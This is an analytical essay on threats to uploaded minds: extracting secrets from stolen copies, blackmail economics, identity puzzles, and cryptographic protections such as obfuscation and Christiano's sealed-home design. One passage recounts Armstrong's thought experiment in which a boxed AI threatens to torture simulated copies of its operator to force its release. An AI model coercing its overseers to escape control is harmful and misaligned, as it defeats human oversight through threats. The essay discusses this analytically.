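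To log in, a participant played the game again for five or six minutes. The game mixed the trained sequence with two others, and the system accepted the participant if they did better on the trained one by a large enough margin. In the first experiment, 35 people recruited online averaged 79.2% correct on the trained sequence and 70.6% on the others. The researchers then showed them sequences and asked how familiar each looked on a scale from 0 to 10. The trained sequence averaged 6.5 and the others 5.15. Participants found the trained sequence slightly more familiar, but were far from being able to recite its 30 keystrokes.

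The method was much less reliable for individuals. Statistical tests could pick out the trained sequence for 25 of the 35 participants. A week after training, the figure was 15 of 32 in a new group, and after two weeks, with a test twice as long, it was 49 of 80. Even at that last rate, a bank would turn away about four in ten of its own customers, which is too many for practical use. *Reinforcing System-Assigned Passphrases* (2018) used implicit learning only to help people remember computer-assigned passphrases. In an online study with 780 participants, 88% of those using the new design could log in after a week. But they knew their passphrases, so a questioner could have made them reveal them.

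Bojinov and colleagues also tested an attack in which an attacker makes a captured user play every possible fragment, then assembles the password from the ones played best. This could work if people play familiar fragments better than unfamiliar ones. The researchers tried all 150 possible three-keystroke fragments. The 34 participants scored 73.9% on fragments from their own sequence and 73.2% on the rest, a difference too small to be reliable.

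Guessing whole sequences also looked very unlikely to work. The paper supposes that an attacker captures 100 users and tests each one nonstop for about a year, which allows 10 million guesses. It estimates the chance of success at about 1 in 65,000, though its own figures give a chance closer to 1 in 25,000. It adds that so much testing might erase the learned sequence, and that somebody would notice the users were missing and cancel their credentials.

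Copying removes most of these obstacles. Nobody goes missing, and a thief can rewind the copy after each test so that testing never damages the memory. A million copies running at a thousand times human speed could test all 248 billion sequences in about 21 hours. That would take about 20 billion hours of subjective time, more computing than most passwords would justify. Testing longer fragments would take much less computing. Each added keystroke multiplies the number of fragments by five, which gives 18,750 fragments of six keystrokes. At five minutes each, one copy could test them all in about 1,560 subjective hours. Bojinov and colleagues thought it likely that the learning would show at some longer length, but had not determined which.

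An implicit password would stop a copy from revealing the sequence in conversation, but a thief may not need the sequence, because the copy has the skill and can play the game to log in. Human captives posed the same risk, so the designers required users to log in in person, in front of a guard who would make sure that nobody used electronics. An emulation would presumably log in over a network, and the server could not distinguish the copy's playing from the original's. The thief could also discover the sequence by recording the three that the server displayed and seeing which one the copy played best.

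### What can be read from a living brain

Experiments on living brains give some idea of how much a thief could learn from a mind that refused to answer. For *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Martinovic, Davies and colleagues used a headset that cost a few hundred dollars and recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Companies sold such headsets for games and relaxation, and outside developers could write apps that collected the data. A malicious app could exploit the P300, a change in the signal about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something that matters to them. The researchers showed 28 participants images of digits, bank cards, faces and maps, and looked for the ones that produced the strongest response.

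The signals reduced uncertainty about the private facts, measured in bits, by about 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. For the first digit of a PIN, the top guess was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) studied the PIN attack in more detail in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*. They could recover part of a PIN with high probability, but consistently recovering all of it remained difficult.

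Scalp recordings are still poor at picking up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. *Comparative Analysis of Tri-Polar Concentric Ring and Conventional Electrodes* (2026) cites an experiment with 57 men in which software correctly identified silently spoken words 34.7% of the time. It also cites a claim of about 84% accuracy for imagined digits in 20 people. Such accuracy could put PINs at risk, but the recordings had been cut into segments that overlapped by 75%, so the software may have been tested on nearly the same data it was trained on.

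Electrodes inside the brain do much better. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people who had little or no intelligible speech because of a stroke or ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Surgeons had implanted small arrays of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. Three of the four tried a system that turned sentences they imagined saying into text in real time. It got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of them tried.

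In those tests the participants were trying to be understood, so the researchers also checked whether the implants would pick up unprompted words. Without mentioning inner speech, they asked two participants to count one kind of shape in a coloured grid. The decoder, limited to number words, produced numbers that tended to rise as the counting went on. Someone silently rehearsing a PIN might be exposed in the same way. When the researchers asked participants to think freely about, say, a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that the system was not yet good enough for conversation, though newer, unpublished trials had gone better.

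In published results, systems that decode attempted speech, in which users try to move their mouths, are much further along than those that decode inner speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with ALS who used one almost daily without researchers present, with a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, gives the accuracy as 99%. *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, November 2026) describes a system that produces audible speech with a 10-millisecond delay and 94% of words intelligible. For inner speech, Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* describes a patient's March 2026 demonstration, but Neuralink had not published accuracy figures in a reviewed paper.

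A thief running an emulation would have far better data than any of these teams. Kunz and colleagues recorded from a few hundred electrodes and had up to an hour of cued inner speech from each participant. The thief could record every simulated neuron, and could rewind the copy and collect training sentences for as long as the computing budget lasted. If inner speech can be decoded from a few hundred electrodes, a copy that stayed silent would probably have little privacy. The thief would still have to get the copy to think of the secret, but it may be hard for a person not to think of a password when asked for it.

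### A mental password, and who can remove it

Kunz and colleagues also made their decoder show no text unless the user first silently said a keyword. They chose "chittychittybangbang" because hardly anyone would think it by accident. One participant tried the system with 40 sentences, each once with the keyword and once without, and it behaved correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

This is a good result for preventing accidents, though it comes from one person and a vocabulary of 50 words. It does not make the keyword a secure password. The decoder has to process the user's inner speech all the time to detect the keyword, and the lock is software that hides the output until the keyword appears, so anyone who can change the software can remove the lock. The man in the long-term study had a "privacy mode" that stopped the recording of his data, and it too depended on the system working as promised.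 A patient can reasonably trust the hospital to maintain such software, but a stolen emulation would be running on software chosen by the thief.

Some implants also send signals into the brain. Deep brain stimulators, which doctors use to treat Parkinson's disease, deliver electrical pulses, and a clinician can adjust their strength and timing wirelessly. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues at Oxford called the unauthorised control of such a device "brainjacking", and warned that an attacker might switch off a treatment, cause pain or impair movement. They knew of no real case. A stimulator affects the brain only through the few contacts a surgeon has placed there, while the operator of an emulation could change any part of it.

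## How would copying change coercion and blackmail?

A kidnapper has to seize a person, feed them and hide them from the police, and if the hostage dies, the kidnapper loses the only thing the family would pay for. Someone who steals a copy of a digital mind avoids these problems, because the original is still at home and the thief can restart the copy from a saved state however badly they harm it. But because nobody is missing, the thief would find it harder to prove that they have a hostage.

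Suppose a thief copies an emulation called Ana. The thief could threaten to hurt the copy unless Ana pays, or make the same threat to her family or employer. If the copy is good enough, the thief could also try to make Ana wonder whether she is the copy.

### Hostage copies

The threat works on Ana only if she believes that the copy exists and can suffer, and that the thief will hurt it if she refuses and leave it alone if she pays. She must also care what happens to it.

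The thief can prove fairly easily that the copy exists by letting it phone Ana. A familiar voice proves little, because criminals already use AI to imitate relatives' voices in phone scams. But Ana can ask the caller about something she has never told anyone or written down.

Copying makes it much harder for a blackmailer to prove that he will stop. A kidnapper who releases a hostage no longer has one, but a thief who deletes a copy of Ana in front of her may have kept others. Gangs that steal data have the same problem. When Britain's National Crime Agency seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had already paid. Ana has less reason to meet the thief's demand because she should expect another.

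The threat can work on her family if they believe the copy can suffer, even if they don't believe it is Ana. Few parents would hang up on a copy with their daughter's voice and memories that is begging for help. Ana can weaken the threat by telling them that she is safe and doesn't want them to pay. If she is dead, the copy may be all they have left of her, and she can't tell them not to pay.

In a short story published online in 2026, foreign officers hold a stolen upload of a billionaire's son and demand the father's secret key to a piece of defence software. The father refuses at first, reasoning that hundreds of thousands of people would die if he gave up the key, which outweighs a few hours of his son's pain. The officers then threaten trillions of simulated hours of torture, and let him read the program's code to confirm that it will stop when he complies. He starts typing, but a hidden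 failsafe destroys the upload before he finishes. The father could only partly verify the officers' promise, because he could tell from the code that one machine would stop, but not whether another machine held a copy.

### Is the copy the same person?

Philosophers disagree about whether Ana should think of the copy's pain as her own. According to a widely held view, which the philosopher Eric Olson sets out in an essay on uploading, a person persists through psychological continuity. Tomorrow's person is you if her mental states resemble yours and yours caused them in the normal way. Two uploads could meet that condition at once. Ana and her stolen copy are both continuous with yesterday's Ana, but one may be in agony while the other is eating breakfast, so they can't be one person in the ordinary sense.

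Derek Parfit responded that psychological continuity matters, rather than identity. Kent describes Parfit's example of a machine that destroys a man and builds an exact replica of him in each of two places. Parfit thought the man would be neither replica, but should regard the outcome as about as good as ordinary survival because he would be psychologically continuous with both. By the same reasoning, if Ana knew a thief was about to copy her, she should care about the copy's future roughly as much as she cares about her own.

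Defenders of branching identity say that both successors are the original person. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, published a defence of this view in 2023 for cases where the original stays awake during the scan. Opponents say that the original's stream of consciousness stays in her own brain, so the upload's stream must be a new one that doesn't continue hers. On the branching view, her stream divides and both branches continue it.

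Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could preserve a person only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel. A person could then have many instances, just as a novel has many copies. This conflicts with the leading theories of identity, which treat a mind as one particular thing, so readers who find an abstract mind absurd may conclude instead that uploading preserves nobody. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* also distinguishes a type from its instances, and applies the distinction to legal and moral responsibility. Olson has long defended the view that people are biological animals, which implies that no emulation is the human it came from. A relative who agreed would see both Ana and the copy as new people with a dead woman's memories.

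Kent warns that a theory of consciousness might give people a reason to treat one successor as the real one, much as genetics changed how people think about fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, a sensible person could have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and having others accept it. DNA then supplied a further fact that many people and legal systems care about.

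These theories differ most in what they imply for someone who has not yet been copied. If both branches will be Ana, she can truthfully say before the theft that she is going to be tortured. Afterwards, even a believer in branching identity should agree that the Ana at home won't feel the copy's pain. A threat made then relies on her concern for somebody else, although that person remembers her childhood and may have been her until an hour ago. Goldwater's comparison doesn't make the threat stronger, since burning one copy of a novel leaves the others unharmed. Ana's response probably depends more on her sympathy than on her theory of identity. The theory matters more to people who are deciding whether to upload, since a blackmailer could threaten them with harm to their future copies.

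A thief might also threaten a thousand copies instead of one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, which would make the larger threat a thousand times worse. Kent imagines one happy life repeated in isolated computers, and finds it hard to believe that a billion identical lives are worth as much as a billion different ones. He also considers the stronger view that the repeats add nothing at all, and argues that tiny differences between them, such as a slightly altered shade of red, would hardly change the answer. If the stronger view also applies to suffering, threatening a thousand identical copies is no worse than threatening one, but someone could agree with Kent about happy lives and still think a second torture as bad as the first.

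### Making a target doubt who she is

A threat to torture someone's copy can work even if he cares nothing about copies, because he may fear that he is the copy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a fortress on the moon. Earth's defenders, who never lie, send him a message saying that they have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his fortress, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil has no sympathy for duplicates, but everything he sees and remembers is consistent with his being either the original or the duplicate. Elga concludes that he should consider the two equally likely and therefore surrender.

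If you are sure several people are in a state that feels exactly like yours, you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of them. So with N duplicates, the chance that you are the original is 1/(N+1).

Elga supports the principle with an argument about a coin toss. While a man called Al sleeps, experimenters make an exact duplicate of him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. In one version, they wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because someone would have woken with the same experience either way, so he should still give heads a 10% chance.

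In the other version both men wake, and each wonders which one he is. Let a be Al's confidence that he is Al. Now someone tells him that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This puts him in the same position as the man who wakes alone, so he should again give heads a 10% chance:

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1−a)) = 0.1

The only solution is a = 1/2. If Al had begun 90% sure that he was Al, the formula would give heads a 50% chance, which is far too high for this coin.

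One objection to the first step is that Al remembers being Al, so perhaps he should trust his memory and conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga answers that the duplicate would have the same memories and draw the same conclusion. If people in this position always reasoned that way, they would be wrong nine times out of ten. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that the principle confuses risk with uncertainty. The odds of a risk are known, as with a fair die, but a person facing uncertainty may have no basis for assigning any probability, including one half. Weatherson adds that principles of this kind tend to give incoherent answers in some paradoxical cases.

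In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, imagined an AI using copies for blackmail. The AI is shut in a sealed computer and can only exchange text with its operator, Dave. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him, all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and inflict a thousand subjective years of torture on each one that refuses to release it. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he isn't one of those copies.

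Dave has good reason to doubt the threat because a text conversation contains far too little information to rebuild his brain. A thief with Ana's saved state can run copies of her, but still has to convince her that some of them share her present experience in every detail. If the theft happened in March and the demand arrives in June, a copy started from the March file would remember nothing of April or May unless the thief had invented two convincing months of life for it. Otherwise, the thief would need a state saved minutes before the message, which would require continuing access to her server. A thief with that much access would probably do better to threaten Ana directly.

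Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could protect himself by building hundreds of duplicates and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The defenders could respond with thousands of duplicates, and he with millions. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blogger who had outlined a similar way to deter AIs guesses that Elga would not really give in, but concedes that the guess is unfalsifiable.

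As a gentler defence, Ana's friends could promise to run copies of her in the same situation and give a good life to each one that refuses. If the thief runs 1,000 copies and her friends run 9,000, then under Elga's principle she should assign only about a 10% chance to being one of the thief's copies. But this defence only works for people whose friends can afford more computing than the thief.

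### What a blackmailer stands to gain

A simple model shows how copying changes the economics. Let q be the chance that the target pays, D the size of the demand, c the cost of stealing the copy, and k the cost of carrying out the threat after a refusal. The blackmailer's average gain is

qD − c − (1−q)k

Suppose the demand is $100,000 and the theft costs $10,000. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

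| Chance of payment | Cost of carrying out the threat | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | −30 |
| 20% | 1 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | −11 |

The first row is like an ordinary kidnapping, where carrying out the threat is a murder that the police will investigate. In the second row, carrying it out takes only some computing, and blackmail is profitable even though four targets in five refuse. The blackmailer breaks even when q, the share of targets who pay, equals (c+k)/(D+k), which is 40% in the first row and about 11% in the second. The third row shows the result when nobody pays.

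A thief can also make several demands after one theft. If the thief sends separate demands to ten of Ana's relatives, the cost of the theft is split ten ways, so the break-even chance of payment falls to just under 2% per demand.

In the model, the blackmailer always carries out the threat. But torturing the copy after a refusal brings in no money, so a blackmailer who cares only about this one case should give up and save the computing costs. One who plans further crimes may want a reputation for carrying out threats, which costs little to keep when computing is cheap.

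The price of computing also limits how large a credible threat can be. If an emulation costs $10 an hour to run, $1,000 pays for 100 hours of torture. A thousand subjective years, as in Armstrong's example, would cost about $88 million per copy, and the trillions of hours in the 2026 story would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Such threats are credible only if computing becomes vastly cheaper or the blackmailer has stolen a great deal of it.

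The model also fails, for a different reason, when the blackmailer is a sadist. If the blackmailer values hurting the copy at $20,000, k is −20, and the average gain is 10 even when nobody pays.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use it on an entire "copy clan", meaning all the copies of one original person. To coerce Ana, the thief would try demands on her copy, rewinding it after each failure as when questioning it for a password, and then send Ana only the demand that worked.

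Good rehearsals can also make blackmail profitable where torture would be expensive or dangerous for the thief. If the thief can predict who will pay, he can threaten only those people and never has to carry out a threat. Suppose one target in five would pay, bringing in an average of $20,000 per target. Subtracting $1,000 for rehearsal and $10,000 in other costs leaves an average gain of $9,000 per target, even if carrying out a threat would cost $50,000.

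A thief saves more effort when the target is a clan. If the thief perfects a demand on one stolen copy and sends it to a thousand members, and it works on only 5% of them, one theft yields fifty payments. The thief would want to send all the demands at once, before members could warn each other. The attack should work best on members that recently separated from the stolen copy.

AI models already run as many instances with the same character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether these instances could share a single mind, located in the model's persistent character traits. It illustrates the problem with the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several instances of an uploaded engineer at once and wipe his memory every day. The main objection is that the instances have no psychological connection to each other and can hold contradictory beliefs. But even if they are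 separate minds, an attack rehearsed on one instance can work on another if they react alike, and their shared traits make that likely.

An attacker could also rehearse today on a crude imitation of a human target, such as a chatbot trained on the person's messages. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) argues that such a "personality clone" can't be more accurate than the person is consistent. It cites an experiment by Park and colleagues in which people asked the same questions two weeks apart did not always give the same answers. It also conjectures that a clone that never bears the consequences of its actions won't develop the caution that people learn from them. If so, the clone might agree to a ransom that the real person would refuse, which would mislead the attacker.

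Instead of money, a blackmailer could demand that Ana accept an edit making her loyal. Bostrom and Shulman mention criminals who alter a victim's mind to exploit it, and they suggest that a mind's earlier saved states could review later changes and veto them. This would help if the thief couldn't access the saved state that reviewed Ana's changes. If the thief had stolen that state, the thief could also test edits on it to find one it would approve.

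### Refusing to pay

In the model, thieves take a loss if they know that Ana never pays, so she has a reason to announce that she won't. But the announcement is easy to make, and someone who would pay has the same reason to make it. Thieves will believe her only if something makes it hard for her to change her mind.

A thief who has a copy of Ana can more easily check whether she really refuses demands. If the thief tries many demands on the copy and gets nothing, the thief will learn that Ana means it and may then send her no threat at all. But by then the thief has already spent the $10,000 and may have hurt the copy. To prevent the theft itself, Ana needs a reputation for refusing that thieves know about beforehand. Bluffing works less well than it would today, because the copy will reveal the bluff.

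Ana can make refusal more reliable by giving up control of her money. A trustee with firm instructions could hold it, and the thief would have no copy of the trustee to rehearse on. Her relatives would need similar arrangements, or the thief would go to them instead. In 1991 Italy passed a law that let courts freeze the assets of kidnap victims' families to stop them from paying ransom. Kidnappings fell over the following years, although police pressure also contributed, and critics said the law encouraged families to hide kidnappings from the authorities.

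An emulation might edit itself so that it couldn't give in to threats. Bostrom and Shulman count stable promises among the possible benefits of modifying minds. The edit would have to be precise, since an emulation that never responded to any threat might also ignore a reasonable warning.

The blackmailer can make commitments too, for instance by setting up a program that automatically tortures the copy after a refusal. If both sides commit, the copy suffers and the blackmailer loses money, so each side wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. Ana could have an assistant delete threats before she reads them, but the blackmailer might then commit to punishing people who refuse to look. Bostrom and Shulman think AI could help by making commitments credible and discouraging tactics that leave everybody worse off. Credible commitments would also help blackmailers, so the benefit depends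 on who gets the technology first.

Anyone following a strict policy also has to distinguish a threat from an offer. If a sadist is already torturing the copy for pleasure and will stop for a fee, paying could leave both sides better off and would not reward blackmail. But if the thief began the torture only to get money, paying encourages other thieves. Ana has little chance of telling these cases apart, and a blackmailer has an incentive to pose as a sadist.

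Another approach is to publish the terms on which anyone may run a copy. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a short story from 2015, is written as a guide from 2040 by an emulation called LoadBear. He lets anyone download and run him, provided they give him a reasonable chance to pay off the cost of running him, let him contact at least one outside body from a list that includes the government of Canada, and don't torture him. In return, he works willingly. If the person running him blocks outside contact, he considers himself free and looks for another server.

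These terms give someone who wants LoadBear's labour a reason to treat him well, because they would lose a cooperative worker if they abused him. They protect him much less against a blackmailer, who needs only his pain and not his cooperation. Check-ins with the outside help to reveal missing copies. In the story, 2,387 LoadBears are running and another 182 have failed to report on schedule. But a copy that a thief runs in secret from the start will never appear in either figure, and the thief could forge the Canadian government's replies.

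### How much torture would there be?

A reader of Hanson's *The Age of Em* argued online that a sadist would eventually get hold of a copy of almost any uploaded person, and that it might be kinder to destroy brains before anyone could scan them. Hanson replied that torture usually isn't profitable, so most of what emulations experience won't be torture. Even if some cruel people were rich enough to pay for a lot of torture, he wrote, it would still be a small fraction of all emulations' experience. He argued that anyone who objected to the absolute amount would also have to object to any growing population, since more people means more suffering of every kind.

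The reader answered that a low average is no comfort to the copy being tortured. If a billion emulations were running and one in ten thousand was being tortured, Hanson would be right about the fraction, but 100,000 minds would be in agony at any moment. Blackmail is also an exception to Hanson's premise, because it can make torture profitable. In the second row of the table, the blackmailer profits while torturing four copies for every ransom received.

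The claim that someone's copy will almost certainly be stolen eventually depends on the risk staying high. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance that a thief gets a copy of someone at least once is 63% after a century and over 99% after five centuries. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years as defences improve, the chance never rises above about 18%, however long the person lives. Nobody has the data to say which assumption is closer to the truth.

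In an earlier online discussion of how to prevent the torture of emulations, one participant proposed giving each emulation control over its own experience, so that a captor could delete it but not hurt it. The designers would have to hide this defence in the code, and a captor with time and skill might still find and remove it. Another participant suggested an association whose members would deal only with each other, accept surprise inspections of their computers, and use force to stop outsiders from running emulations. A critic pointed out that few people would accept surprise inspections of their homes to prevent child abuse. The inspectors would also need a way to recognise torture, since some emulations might choose frightening or painful simulations, and a captor could coach a prisoner to say it had chosen them.

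## Can cryptography or hardware stop a mind from being copied?

Anyone who can read a file can copy it. Film studios have fought piracy for decades, but a player has to decode a film to show it, and pirates can capture it at that point. A digital mind has the same weakness. Its owner can't count on keeping thieves away from the data, so the best defence is to make sure a stolen copy is unreadable or won't run.

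A mind is easy to protect while it is in storage. Ordinary encryption takes very little computation and makes a saved state unreadable to anyone without the key, which the owner could split among friends. A running mind is harder to protect because a normal processor works on decrypted data, and whoever controls the processor can read that data.

An emulation could avoid the problem by keeping its own computer in a locked room, if the law let it own the computer and the room. But emulations that wanted to talk to each other at high speed would probably gather in large data centres, where they would depend on whoever ran the building.

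### A sealed home

In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sketched a way for an emulation to live on a stranger's computer. He wanted the emulation to control its own mind and surroundings. It would live in a comfortable virtual home, decide who could speak to it and how they appeared, and pause itself whenever it liked. He also wanted to stop anyone from copying or rewinding it without permission.

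Christiano would write software for the home, join it to the mind, and obfuscate the two together, so that the emulation controls its surroundings. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can work out its secrets from the code. The emulation would then give the obfuscated program to the operator and destroy every unprotected copy of itself. Destroying every copy depends on trust, because whoever scanned the brain once had the scan in readable form and could have kept a copy. Someone could also scan the preserved slices of brain again if they still exist.

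The program contains a controller with a secret key. Between steps the operator stores the mind's state, but only in a form that the controller has encrypted and signed. To move the mind forward, the operator gives the controller this sealed state and an input, such as a message from a friend. The controller then:

1. checks the signature on the state, and stops if it is wrong;
2. decrypts the state;
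3. applies the mind's rule to the state and the input, which gives a new state and an output;
4. encrypts and signs the new state;
5. returns the new sealed state and the output.

The operator sees the emulation's inputs and outputs but never its state. Changing even one bit of the sealed state invalidates the signature, so the operator can't edit the emulation. Inputs go to the home first, and the emulation decides what the home lets through.

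An attacker could still look for a bug in the home's software by sending it trillions of malicious inputs. Christiano thinks writing secure software for the home would be easier in the long run than making the cryptography fast enough. An attacker might also persuade the emulation to hand over its source code, so he suggests that the emulation might deny itself the ability to read that code.

### Computing on encrypted data

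The controller has to use its key on a machine whose owner can watch every step. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, solves part of this problem.

A toy version needs only arithmetic and a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), it adds a small even number and a multiple of 101. A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714, and a 0 might become 0 + 4 + 4 × 101 = 408. To decrypt, it divides by 101 and takes the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. The remainder is 7 for 714 and 4 for 408.

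Someone who doesn't know the secret number can still calculate with the encrypted bits. Adding 714 and 408 gives 1,122, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by the secret number. Because 11 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1, the correct answer to 1 + 0. Multiplying them gives 291,312, which leaves a remainder of 28. Because 28 is even, the product decrypts to 0, the correct answer to 1 × 0. Any computation on bits can be built from these two operations, so an operator could in principle apply a mind's whole rule to its encrypted state and get the encrypted next state.

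Computation makes the remainders grow, and decryption can fail when they get too large. Multiplying 291,312 by 714 should give a remainder of 28 × 7 = 196, but 196 is larger than 101, so the remainder is 95, which is odd and decrypts to 1 instead of the correct 0. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry solved this problem by running the decryption procedure itself on encrypted data, which produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with a small remainder. This refreshing step made unlimited computation on encrypted data possible, but it is also one of the main reasons such computation is slow.

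Homomorphic encryption would not protect an emulation by itself. Someone needs the key to read the emulation's output, and that person could also decrypt the emulation. The operator can also change the encrypted data without being able to read it. For example, adding 1 to the ciphertext 408 gives 409, which turns the hidden 0 into a 1. Christiano's controller deals with both problems by holding the key and checking signatures, but this only works if nobody can extract the key from the controller.

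### Hiding a key inside a program

Ideal obfuscation would reveal nothing about a program beyond what someone could learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. *Obfuscation* (2026), a post on the website of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, explains that the proof relies on the fact that a program can take its own code as input.

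A program can be written to give a secret answer to a secret question. It also accepts other programs as inputs, and reveals a password if one of them gives the same answer to the same question. Someone who can only send inputs can't write a program that passes, because they don't know the question or the answer, but someone who has the code, however scrambled, can submit the program to itself and read the password. This proves that no general method can offer the ideal guarantee. Such programs are contrived, though, and the proof leaves open whether a particular mind could be hidden.

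Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which researchers have pursued since. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For instance, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are different instructions for the same calculation. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a method that achieves this but is too slow to be practical. It lists every program of the same size that does the same thing and keeps the one that comes first in alphabetical order. Both versions of the calculation then turn into the same file, so nobody can tell which one it came from.

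As *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts, Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient obfuscator meeting this definition is the best possible one. If any efficient method can hide a secret in a program of a given size, this one hides it too, even though the definition doesn't mention keys or secrets.

For years every proposed construction either broke or depended on a component that nobody knew how to build. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai produced one that rested on assumptions cryptographers had already studied and trusted. Theorists call it efficient because its running time is polynomial, but the polynomial is so large that the construction is not efficient in practice.

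### What protection would cost

*Obfuscation* puts the running time of such schemes above λ¹⁰, where λ measures how hard a scheme is to break and is usually 100 or 120. If λ is 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) concludes that running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a faster obfuscation method that replaces a chain of repeated encryptions with matrix multiplication. The method relies on newer, less tested assumptions and is still infeasible for useful programs. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a summary of an interview with members of the same research team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. PSE's *Machina iO*, the team's roadmap, sets a 2026 goal of 64 bits or more and lists the whole project as 10% complete.

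Christiano estimated in 2021 that obfuscation slowed a program by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. He doubted that further research would make it fast enough for a whole mind, so he proposed obfuscating only the small controller. The operator's ordinary computers would do most of the computation, either on homomorphically encrypted data or by a faster method designed for brain models. The controller would then check a short proof that they had done it correctly. He guessed that homomorphic encryption might end up 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. Today it is often thousands of times slower, and sometimes much worse. He would not have been surprised if the whole scheme slowed computation by a factor of 2, but he also thought a factor of 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

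The table applies these factors to an emulation that costs $10 an hour to run unprotected at human speed. The last row assumes that every operation in the mind slows down by a factor of λ¹⁰.

| Slowdown | Cost of one subjective hour | Time to live one day on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 | 2 days |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 27 years |
| 10¹⁰ | $100 billion | 27 million years |
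| 10²⁰ | $10²¹ | 270 quadrillion years |

Even the protection in the first row would be too expensive for most workers. If Hanson is right that competition pushes wages close to the cost of hardware, an emulation that costs $20 an hour to run can't compete with unprotected ones that sell an hour's work for $11. It could afford protection only if it were rich or had rare skills, or if someone else paid. Christiano likewise expects most digital people would never have this kind of protection, and hopes they would have other reasons to feel safe.

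### Why a mind cannot detect rewinding

Even a perfectly obfuscated emulation could relive the same day many times without knowing it, because loading an old state also resets every memory and record inside the program. The operator could therefore question it repeatedly, as a thief could with an unprotected copy. The emulation can detect this only with help from something outside the program that the operator can't reset.

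Phones have had the same problem. An iPhone limits how many times someone can guess the passcode. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a security researcher at Cambridge, got past the limit on an iPhone 5c by removing and copying its memory chip. After a few wrong guesses he restored the old contents, which also reset the count of wrong guesses. Newer iPhones keep the count in a separate chip designed to resist this.

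Christiano would protect an emulation with a similar chip. The chip holds a secret key and a counter. It signs each input together with the current count, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if it carries the chip's signature and the next number in the sequence. Suppose the chip has reached 9,000 and the operator loads an old state that is waiting for input 5,001. The chip will never sign another input numbered 5,001, so the operator can only supply the same input the emulation received the first time.

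That still lets the operator replay exactly the same life as often as computing power allows. An interrogator would learn nothing new from a replay, but a sadist who had once got a cruel message past the home's filters could make the emulation receive it again and again. Whether the repeats add suffering depends on how the dispute about identical copies is resolved.

An emulation that wanted a second instance could create one by linking it to another chip. To avoid relying on a chip the operator holds, it could have a trusted service elsewhere do the counting, but it would then have to wait for a reply before every new input.

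### Devices that reveal one secret

Christiano also describes a version that uses a simpler device, which holds two secrets and can reveal either one but never both. A trusted manufacturer makes the devices and gives each a serial number. Each device's two secrets are the manufacturer's signatures on its serial number followed by 0 and on its serial number followed by 1.

The emulation names 100 devices that it will use to check its next step. The operator then supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 more devices to use afterwards. The controller runs these through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, here 100 bits, that is practically impossible to predict or match. For each device, the operator must reveal the 0 secret or the 1 secret, depending on the corresponding bit.

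With only four devices, one input might produce 0110 and another 0011. An operator who had used the first input would already have taken the 1 secret from the second device and the 0 secret from the fourth. The other input requires the opposite secrets, which those two devices no longer reveal. With 100 devices, two inputs would almost certainly produce strings that differ somewhere. But every step uses up 100 devices. If the operator collected inputs and delivered them once a minute, one emulation would need 144,000 devices a day.

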